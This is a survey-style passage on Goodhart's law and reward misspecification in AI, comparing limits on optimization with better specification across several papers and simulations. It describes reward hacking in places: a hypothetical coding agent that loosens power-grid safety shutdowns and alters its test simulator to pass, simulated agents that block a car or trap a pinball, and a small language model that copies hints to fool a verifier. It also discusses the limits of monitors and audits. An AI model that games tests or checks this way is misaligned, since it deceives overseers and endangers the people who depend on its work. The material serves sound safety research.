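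*Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, another of Armstrong's essays, applies the idea to 1,005 variables. The AI knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and spending *x* units on a variable raises it from 0 to √*x*. If the objective counts only the five known variables, the AI raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at zero. If the objective is the *lowest* value among the 105 variables people care about, the AI has to spread its budget more widely. Armstrong makes some of the unknown variables take 40 times as many units to raise to a given level. If there are 40 of these, the chance that people care about at least one is almost 99 per cent, so the AI raises all 1,005 variables together.

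With that protection, the budget raises each variable only to about 0.6, so the five that people certainly care about lose more than 95 per cent of their former value. A better list of what matters would recover much of this loss, so designers have a reason to keep working on the specification after they have made the agent cautious.

Armstrong prefers such mixtures to a rule that always guards against the worst hypothesis. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he points out that a worst-case rule may sacrifice any amount of value for a tiny chance of improving whichever variable is doing worst. He argues that if designers have a good reason to think caution would help, they can include that reason in the mixture and weigh it against other considerations. A reader countered with the example of an opponent who hides landmines along every route, where the worst case deserves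 special attention because the opponent is trying to bring it about.

### When the prior gives the true objective little or no weight

Armstrong's argument depends on several conditions. The AI must weigh all its hypotheses instead of acting on the most probable one, and it must put them on comparable scales, so that it doesn't pursue an objective merely because high scores on it are easy to get. It must know about diminishing returns. Its hypotheses must also include the true objective, and it must not assign that objective an unfairly low probability. Armstrong considers this last condition the hardest to ensure. If human values are complicated, any preference for simple hypotheses lowers the probability of the true objective.

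Abram Demski doubts that the mixture helps enough. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he asks why averaging several slightly wrong objectives should give anything better than another slightly wrong objective. He also withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning fully corrects regressional errors, because this is true only if the prior is right.

Demski observes that the true objective is guaranteed some consideration only if its weight is more than one half. If every objective is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight *w*, a plan that is perfect by the true objective scores at least *w* in the mixture. A plan with true value *t* scores at most *wt* + (1 − *w*), so a maximizer can prefer it only if *t* is at least 2 − 1/*w*. With a weight of 90 per cent, the chosen plan has a true value of at least 0.89. The guarantee falls to 0.33 at 60 per cent and disappears at 50 per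 cent. An AI that gives the true objective 40 per cent would sacrifice it completely for a plan that fully satisfies all the others.

This is a worst case, and Demski expects real mixtures to do better, because hypotheses get a high weight by fitting the same evidence about people and so should agree about many plans. Armstrong replied that the losses will also be limited if the true objective falls steeply when some important variable is lost, because neglecting that variable would then greatly lower the AI's score. Both replies depend on knowing the true objective's shape or how closely it resembles the alternatives.

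If the true objective has zero prior probability, the guarantee no longer holds and further evidence can't restore it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If people want the robot in the earlier example to stay in the middle, but it considers only the left and right squares, every observation moves probability between two wrong answers. The robot may become certain of one of them or, as Demski warns, swing between them indefinitely as inconsistent evidence arrives. Armstrong agrees that Goodhart losses will always remain if the AI's hypotheses leave out a key variable.

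Armstrong has proposed two ways to avoid the omission. One is to define the true objective as the result of a specified procedure for working out human preferences, which would place it among the hypotheses by definition. Demski was not convinced, partly because he doubts that people have an exact objective for the procedure to find. The other, described in Armstrong's AXRP interview, is to have an AI generate new candidate objectives whenever its picture of the world changes. When it discovers that smiles and the word "happy" don't always occur together, it would produce a candidate for each instead of assuming that they mean the same thing. Armstrong says that no theory shows that this must succeed or must fail, and he considers how hard it is to be more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

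## Mathematical models that compare both kinds of remedy

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes a safe base policy, and the 2ε bound assumes a proxy that is accurate everywhere. Because each result relies on an assumption that favors its own remedy, designers can't use the two results to decide which remedy to prefer. Applying both kinds of remedy to the same flawed proxy would be a fairer test.

### A proxy that omits something people value

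*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) compares both kinds of remedy, using a model close to Russell's remark about neglected variables. The true objective depends on several attributes of the world that compete for shared resources, and the proxy covers only some of them. According to Cross and colleagues, the paper finds conditions under which every proxy that misses an attribute is catastrophic.

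For example, suppose a town has 12 units of money to divide among buses, parks and clinics, and each service is worth the square root of what the town spends on it. An agent takes over the budget, using a proxy objective that counts only buses and parks.

| Stage | Buses | Parks | Clinics | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 3 units unspent | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The agent has spent the spare money | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
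| The agent has also taken the clinics' money | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The true value rises while the spare money lasts, then falls once the agent starts taking money from the clinics, and ends lower than it began. If the value of each service were the logarithm of its budget instead of the square root, the loss would grow without limit as the clinics' budget approached zero.

Limiting the agent's impact on the omitted attribute works well here. If the agent is not allowed to change the clinics' budget, it stops at a true value of 6, the highest possible for this town. With that budget fixed, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value, however hard the agent searches, as long as the proxy values buses and parks correctly.

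But the agent still neglects attributes that were neglected at the start. Suppose the town had begun with 4 units each for buses and parks, 1 for clinics and 3 unspent. The agent would split the spare money between buses and parks and reach a true value of 5.69, leaving the clinics at 1. Designers also have to specify what the agent must leave unchanged. If they know that the proxy omits clinics, they could simply add clinics to it. They could instead tell the agent to leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, which requires no list, but almost any action would break that rule.

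The alternative is to update the proxy interactively. Suppose each service starts with 4 units and people review the budget every time the agent has moved one unit. The agent takes one unit from the clinics, and the true value falls from 6 to about 5.97. People notice and supply a proxy that includes clinics, so they lose about 0.03 instead of 1.1. This works only if people review often enough for the agent's speed and can undo the damage. The agent must also accept the new proxy, which the off-switch results show designers can't assume.

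The two remedies work better together. In the town that starts with 1 unit for clinics, the agent first improves buses and parks while clinics are frozen, which brings the true value to 5.69. People then switch to a proxy for parks and clinics and freeze buses, which raises the value to 5.95. A third proxy, for buses and clinics, raises it to 5.99. The true value never falls, even though each proxy covers only two of the three services.

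Neth reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result in 2026. According to Cross and colleagues, he found it insightful but objected that it covers only proxies that leave out attributes. He thinks proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true objective deserve study too. Suppose the town's proxy adds up spending on all three services, counting each unit as 1.1 for buses and 1 for parks or clinics. This proxy ignores diminishing returns, so a maximizer spends all 12 units on buses. The true value is then 3.46, which is lower than when the proxy left out clinics.

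Neth's objection affects which remedies work. A rule that protects omitted attributes does nothing here, because the proxy omits none. A cap on how far any budget may move would still help, and so would regular review. The impact limit in the original model works because it happens to guard against the kind of mistake the designers made.

### A reward signal that is sometimes wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states of the world, for example because a sensor is broken or the agent has tampered with it. Cross and colleagues summarize the central result as a proof that the agent can't learn the true reward function.

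An example with two states shows why. An agent observes a reward of 1 in state A and 0.8 in state B. A is better if both signals are accurate, but B is better if A's sensor is stuck at 1 and the true reward there is 0. The agent observes the same rewards in both cases, however often it visits the two states.

Everitt and colleagues consider both richer feedback and quantilizing as remedies. To see what quantilizing can achieve, suppose an agent can move to any of 1,000 states and stay there. The observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At most 10 states have a corrupt reward signal, and the true reward in those states may be 0. In the worst case, the corrupt states are those with the highest observed rewards.

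| How the agent chooses a state | Lowest possible average true reward |
|---|---|
| Highest observed reward | 0 |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | 0 |
| At random from the top 2 per cent | 0.49 |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | 0.85 |
| At random from the top 50 per cent | 0.73 |
| At random from all states | 0.49 |

These guarantees depend on there being at most 10 corrupt states. If up to 100 might be corrupt, even the best choice of *q* guarantees only about 0.56.

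Richer feedback lets the agent learn about a state from sources other than that state's own signal. Suppose five sources report on each state and at most two of them are corrupt. The other reports all agree, so the agent can identify the true reward. It can then safely maximize that reward and earn at least 0.99, since at least one of the top 11 states is genuine.

This requires the sources to fail independently. If all five reports reach the agent through one screen that it can alter, they amount to a single source. Occasional random errors are also harder to handle than a firm limit of two. If each report independently misjudges whether a state is good 10 per cent of the time, a majority of five will misjudge about 0.9 per cent of states, or about nine of the 1,000, and a maximizer could still choose one of them. Unless the feedback is good enough to rule out every such error, it makes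 sense to quantilize as well.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In the town example, people could fix the proxy by adding one word. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say it is unclear whether designers could easily avoid the disasters in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. They therefore ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before an agent can safely maximize it.

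In their model, a designer describes those preferences once, before the agent has learned how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them. The result doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating people. But much of the appeal of consequentialist objectives is that they can reward an agent for curing cancer even when its designers don't know how to.

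Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a threshold somewhere between two benchmarks. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best expected result of any policy chosen without information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly initialized controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, the "primordial value", is the best expected result of maximizing an objective chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random objective, for example, might rearrange the whole world.

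One of their examples is a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen when a high sensor reading triggers a protective equipment shutdown. The agent raises the shutdown limits and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes reduce the number of power cuts but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An untrained agent could hardly do this because it would struggle to write code that anyone accepted.

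The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information for a proxy whose maximizer stays at or above the threshold. Let *T* be the threshold and *B* the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, with *B* no greater than *T*. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about by trying. Then the proxy must contain at least

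(1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *B*))]

bits of information about the true objective. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence measured in bits. With *T* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.001, it is about 4 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has only a one in a million chance of being within reach, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. When a person says which of two outputs is better, the answer supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such answers.

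A simplified case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Outcomes fall at random into groups, and the designer doesn't know which one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will carry out the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in many groups. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The proxy then needs about 4 bits per group, or 4,000 in total. If the designer had known which group was attainable, around ten bits would have been enough to identify a safe outcome in it, so nearly all of the 4,000 bits deal with groups that turn out to be unattainable.

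For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The first seems too high, because singling out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits will single one out, however long its full description is. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or each outcome is very unlikely to be attainable.

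### Whether outcomes are really independent

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. Under this assumption, learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Reward models are useful because preferences about different outcomes are related, so the assumption needs testing.

Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and the rewards of different categories are independent. The same bound holds, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable category. They argue that this makes little difference, because a category is no easier to reach than any one of its members if a policy always leads to a definite outcome and the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable.

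This argument depends heavily on attainability being all or nothing. If instead each outcome independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, a category of 10,000 outcomes would have a 99.995 per cent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome. The minimum in the earlier example would then fall from 4,000 bits to about 4, because an agent that can keep the lights on in many ways doesn't need a separate plan for each one.

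However, a category that broad may not have a uniform reward. "The lights stay on" includes cases where the agent has disabled the protective shutdowns. Splitting the category to exclude them makes each part harder to attain and raises the minimum again. So the amount of information needed depends on whether people's preferences divide the world into a few broad categories or many narrow ones. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

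The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. That is doubtful, because people have arranged the world to suit themselves, making food, light and medical help easier to obtain than they would be by chance. If valued outcomes tend to be attainable, a designer may need to specify less. The theorem concerns an agent that maximizes its proxy exactly, but Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually deploy systems with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly optimize an outcome-based objective. They leave the safety of such systems as an open question.

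### Goldilocks' Law

The same model also gives a reason to limit optimization. Marklund and colleagues apply the KL penalty to an agent's choice of policy, with λ = 1/β as the optimization pressure. The base policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies. Under their "Goldilocks' Law", for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy containing at most that many bits lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some λ above zero. This requires only that some of the base policy's choices sometimes turn out better than others.

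The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise. Reducing η makes the information in the proxy arbitrarily small. As λ rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the base policy's choices, which is positive.

Suppose one policy is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the agent has no idea which is which. Choosing at random has an expected value of 0.5. With η = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, the proxy contains less than 0.004 bits of information about which policy is better. Yet setting λ = 0.1 raises the expected value to about 0.5025, so a little optimization is slightly better than none.

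In this example, stronger optimization would do even better, because a full maximizer would pick the better policy about 53 per cent of the time. The law therefore proves only that the curve can rise at first. Proving that it then peaks and falls also requires the earlier theorem, under which a full maximizer ends up below the threshold if the proxy contains too little information.

The constructed proxy is also convenient because its errors are random noise. For other proxies, the initial slope calculated in the proof is the average covariance between proxy score and true value across the base policy's choices. If this covariance is negative, even slight optimization reduces true value. This might happen when a reward model favours long answers on questions where longer answers tend to be worse. Designers can estimate the covariance by checking a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is much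 easier than checking extreme behaviour. But the estimate can only help them decide whether to begin optimizing, not when to stop.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They add that because data, computing power and models are finite, a trained system would depart from even a perfect objective. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. But such a limit is hard to set without knowing the breaking point, because nobody can tell whether the limit falls before it. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that designers know how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

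### Learning preferences while the agent acts

Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest having the agent learn preferences online to avoid that loss. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent act. The agent could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what the designer wants by observing the environment. They expect this to reduce how much the designer must specify in advance, but they don't prove that it prevents catastrophe.

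In the case with 1,000 groups, an agent that first learned which group was attainable and then asked about it would need about ten bits from the designer instead of thousands. But the designer would have to recognize a safe outcome from the agent's description before the agent acted, because feedback after a blackout comes too late to prevent it. The agent would also have to keep asking after it became confident, and an agent that defers only because it is uncertain might not.

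### What a verifier cannot reveal

More data doesn't always supply the missing information. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which developers train a language model to produce responses that a verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call accepted errors. The verifier gives every response it accepts the same reward.

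The acceptance rate can therefore rise while the number of correct responses falls. Suppose acceptance rises from 60 to 80 per cent while the share of errors among accepted responses rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Responses that are both accepted and correct then fall from 42 to 32 per cent of the total, even though the training reward has increased by a third.

Training can favour errors even though they earn no more than correct responses. In one of the paper's examples, a model has three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one. Exact gradient ascent changes the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct responses at a rate of

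(1 − *p*)(*p*_H − *p*_G),

where *p* is the probability of acceptance, *p*_H that of the error and *p*_G that of the correct response. If the model starts with a 30 per cent chance of the error and a 20 per cent chance of the correct response, the rate is 0.05 and the error gains ground. If the two chances are reversed, the error loses ground.

In larger models, different responses share parameters. Let **s**_G, **s**_H and **s**_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues prove that the error share *h* among accepted responses grows exactly when

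(**s**_H − **s**_G) · (**s**_G − **s**_N) + *h*|**s**_H − **s**_G|² > 0.

The squared term is never negative, and it increases with *h* if the directions stay the same, so errors can reinforce their own growth. The other term is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct ones. It can be negative enough to stop the errors from growing.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't guarantee that a developer will spot the errors, even if it contains every prompt, response, reward and parameter update. Two programs, A and B, might both pass the tests. In one possible world, A is correct and B fails on an input that no test covers, while in another the roles are reversed. Training starts from the same model in both worlds. Given the same random choices, it draws the same responses and the verifier returns the same rewards,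 so every update is the same and the two records are identical.

A monitor that reads only the record must make the same judgement in both worlds, so it is wrong about A in one of them. The same argument applies to any method that uses the record to adjust training. If the method makes B less likely, it reduces errors in the first world and correct answers in the second. No such method can be guaranteed to reduce errors while preserving correct answers in every world that fits the record.

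A KL penalty limits how far training goes, which restricts how much the error rate can change. If training starts at the reference model with 60 per cent acceptance, exact gradient ascent with a penalty of β = 10 keeps the divergence below 0.4/10 = 0.04 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of an accepted error then stays within √(0.04/2), or about 14 percentage points, of its starting value. To guarantee a change of at most 1 percentage point with this bound, a developer would need β = 2,000. But the same inequality would then keep the acceptance rate within 1 percentage point of its starting value, so training would achieve almost nothing.

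A penalty can even make errors more common. If the reference model chooses a correct answer and an accepted error equally often, and the current model already chooses the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, the penalty pulls the current model back towards the reference model's higher error rate.

The result rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible world, but a penalty may still work well on a particular task. The possible worlds include strange ones, such as one where a program that memorizes the test answers is correct and an ordinary solution is wrong. A developer who knows what the task requires can rule out that world. The proof compares two possible worlds, so it no longer applies once one of them is ruled out. A reference model that rarely makes errors also helps, because it already contains information about correctness.

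### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues add the missing information through audits, which reveal whether a response that the verifier accepted is correct. Adjusting the model's parameters to make audited errors less likely may also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters.

An example with two parameters shows the problem and the proposed solution. Suppose the gradient of the probability of acceptance is (1, 0) and the gradient of the probability of an error is (0.3, 0.4). The probability of acceptance is the sum of the probabilities of an error and a correct response, so the gradient for correct responses is the difference, (0.7, −0.4). Each entry below is the rate at which a small step changes the probability.

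| Step | Acceptance | Errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly against errors: (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| With the acceptance component removed: (0, −0.4) | 0 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

The direct step reduces both errors and correct responses. "Projected audit correction" removes the part of the step that would change acceptance, so any fall in errors must come with an equal rise in correct responses.

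Ordinary training on the verifier's reward continues at the same time, and in this example it pushes errors up at a rate of 0.3. The correction needs a strength λ above 0.3/0.16, or about 1.9, before errors actually fall. Moya and colleagues also bound the error share over a stretch of training. If *D* is the greatest upward pressure from the verifier's reward on the log-odds of an error among accepted responses, and κ measures how effective the correction is, then after time *t* the share is at most

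e^(−λκ*t*) *h*₀ + (*D*/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκ*t*)),

where *h*₀ is the initial share. With *h*₀ = 50 per cent, λκ = 2 and *D* = 0.4, the limit falls to about 11 per cent at *t* = 1 and eventually approaches 5 per cent.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, correct labels, audits that cover every error the model might make during training, and a correction that remains effective throughout. Partial audits can be enough if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest. Developers can also audit at random and give each discovered error more weight to make up for the ones they missed. An error in a response that had a 1 per cent chance of being audited would count 100 times, so the estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. This guarantee doesn't cover any kind of accepted response that the audit never examines.

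### Experiments with bandits and a language model

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple problems in which an agent makes one choice for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. Acceptance started at two-thirds. When errors made up 10 per cent of accepted responses at the start, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout the recorded training. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

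The features of the rejected responses mattered as well as the starting proportions. When the researchers changed these features but kept acceptance at two-thirds and errors at 30 per cent, correctness fell early in one case, fell late in another and kept rising in a third. So a developer who knew the initial error rate still couldn't predict whether training would go wrong.

They also tested a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, using two opposite definitions of which accepted responses were correct. They recorded how often an update reduced errors without reducing correct responses. Without a penalty, updates met this standard at every recorded time under the first definition and never under the second. With the strongest penalty, updates never met it under the first definition and met it less than 25 per cent of the time under the second. No update met it under both. Adjusting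 the penalty changed the definition under which updates could meet the standard, and it was impossible to tell from the verifier's record which definition was true.

With full audits, the projected correction raised correctness and reduced errors throughout training. The direct correction initially reduced both correctness and errors, as in the two-parameter example. When the researchers instead audited a fixed set of responses, many errors remained in the neural network if the set contained few of them, while broader coverage brought the final error probability close to zero.

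The language model experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair but a wrong beginning. Copying the hint therefore satisfied the verifier without solving the task. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct responses, 30 per cent wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 40 per cent responses it rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

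| Training | Result on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4 per cent accepted, 2.2 per cent correct |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2 per cent correct |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2 per cent correct |

Auditing a quarter of the responses instead of all of them lowered correctness by only 2 percentage points. This is encouraging because the model was trained with ordinary sampled updates, while the theorem assumes exact gradient flow. But the task suits audits unusually well. A program can check every digit, so the labels are exact and easy to produce, and the initial training made the error common enough for random audits to find it often. If an error occurred once in 10,000 accepted responses, auditing a quarter of them would find one error per 40,000 accepted responses on average. For a long piece of research or a large software project,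 a person might need hours for each audit and could still get it wrong.

### Results of the four models

| Model | What limiting achieves | What better information achieves | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: omitted attributes | Gains in the proxy are real while omitted attributes stay fixed | Updating the proxy stops a loss soon after it begins | Limiting: neglected attributes don't improve, and someone must say what to protect. Information: frequent review, and damage that people can undo |
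| Everitt and colleagues: corrupted reward | Quantilizing keeps much of the reward if few signals are corrupt (0.85 out of 1 in the example) | Enough independent reports reveal the true reward, so the agent can maximize it | Limiting: the best states, and a known limit on corruption. Information: several sources that don't fail together |
| Marklund and colleagues: a proxy fixed in advance | For some proxies with very little information, light optimization beats none | A maximizer can be safe only if the proxy has enough information; online learning may reduce the amount needed in advance | Limiting: much of the agent's potential value, and an unknown stopping point. Information: possibly a prohibitive number of bits, or continual feedback |
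| Moya and colleagues: a faulty verifier | A KL penalty bounds the change in the error rate but can't guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers | Audits can reduce errors and increase correct answers together | Limiting: a tight bound also prevents improvement. Information: accurate audits that cover the errors the model makes |

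## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulator, researchers can write down the true objective, hide it from the agent and measure how much worse the agent does on it by pursuing a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when the agent improves but the proxy stays the same. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, the Atari game Riverraid and the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes. For each proxy they trained agents of many sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

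### More capable agents with the same proxy

Larger agents generally scored higher on the proxy. With five of the nine proxies, they scored lower on the true objective, and in four of those five cases the score dropped suddenly at a particular agent size.

| Simulator | Error in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
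| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
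| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic cases, a self-driving car has to join a busy highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merge and slow the other cars a little. Agents above a certain size stop the car on the ramp and keep it there. Suppose the 19 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second if the self-driving car stays on the ramp, and all 20 travel at 25 if it merges. The average speed is then 25 if the car merges and 28.5 if it stops. The passengers in the stopped car never arrive, but its speed of zero counts for only a twentieth of the average. Developers who had tested only the smaller agents would have had no reason to expect larger ones to stop the car.

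Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, training for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although increasing the agent's size had not lowered it. With the shooting penalty, by contrast, larger agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points, so greater capability improved performance on both objectives.

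Most of the harmful proxies were reasonable. Across sample runs, they usually correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even for agents whose training had lowered the true reward. Of the proxies the team checked, only average speed at the merge correlated negatively with it.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one. Their three detectors measured how differently the two agents would act in the same situations. Of the 74 agents the team collected, one researcher judged 38 problematic based on their true rewards. A useful detector should score a problematic agent higher than an acceptable one, which guessing achieves half the time. The best result was 89 per cent, but each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks. Differences from the trusted agent's behaviour were therefore an unreliable sign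 of harm.

### Penalizing unusual situations instead of unusual actions

An agent that deviates only slightly from the usual action at each step can still end up in a very unusual state. In the glucose simulator, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, penalizes each small change only slightly. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead proposed penalizing changes in how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there.

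They first defined reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A reward unrelated to the designers' aims is therefore not a proxy, and a policy that earns even modestly more true reward than the base policy isn't hacking. Unlike the 2ε bound, this definition allows the proxy to have errors of any size in situations that the base policy never reaches.

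The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation, *g* the rise in proxy reward, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. If rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward rises by at least

(*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*.

With *g* = 1, χ² = 1 and *r* = 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. With *r* = 0.5, the guaranteed rise is only 0.27. If the agent needs a divergence of χ² = 4 to gain the same proxy reward, the bound is negative even at *r* = 0.8, so the true reward might fall. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties based only on action probabilities can almost never give such a guarantee.

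They tested the idea in three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, as well as in a small grid world and on a language model. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it. Higher numbers are better in every row below.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
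|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

(For the language model, which writes a single response, penalizing visited states amounts to penalizing actions.)

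Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in every environment. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of that damage, but it barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic simulator and didn't improve on it in the glucose simulator. The penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in every environment.

The last column shows roughly how much a perfect specification would have helped. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the penalized agents achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator they achieved only 11 per cent, probably because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. The column isn't an upper limit, since the penalized agents in the grid world did better than those trained on the true reward.

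These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. Each is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that earned the most *true* reward, but designers who could consult the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. In theory, designers can set the strength from the correlation, which they could estimate by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour. The chi-squared penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths than the others, but their results still depended on what was penalized. In the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy and worse than either penalty on actions.

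Penalizing divergence in visited states is also harder to implement, because developers have to estimate it, while they can calculate divergence in action probabilities directly. To make the estimate, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and kept updating it as the agent changed.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

A quantilizer imposes a stricter limit, because it cannot make any option more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base policy does. In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading proxies. In Mountain Car, the player must drive out of a valley to a finish line as quickly as possible, and the proxy rewards being far to the right at each step. In Hopper, a simulated robot must move forward without falling, and the proxy is how far it leans forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's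 own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. The true score subtracts points for this trick.

The base policy was a collection of human play, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of pinball. The Hopper attempts took Carey and a volunteer about four hours. Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the attempts in the top fraction *q* by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator of all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

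The reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy scores and low true scores in all three games. One stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, one leaned forward until it fell over, and one trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat them every time. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with *q* = 1 per cent. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilizing outperformed the baselines on all three tasks.

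Pinball should have been the most favourable case, because it is the only one of the three games where the proxy can never underrate a player, so the quantilizer's bound applies. But the bound assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the part of the base policy with the highest proxy scores. Carey's networks had to learn that part from examples, and a smaller *q* left them fewer examples. One per cent of the data is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only about four games in pinball. Hopper had another advantage because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better. Imitating the players with the highest proxy scores therefore meant imitating good players.

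Quantilizing avoided the failures of maximizing the proxy, but in two of the three games designers would have done better to ignore the proxy and copy people.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

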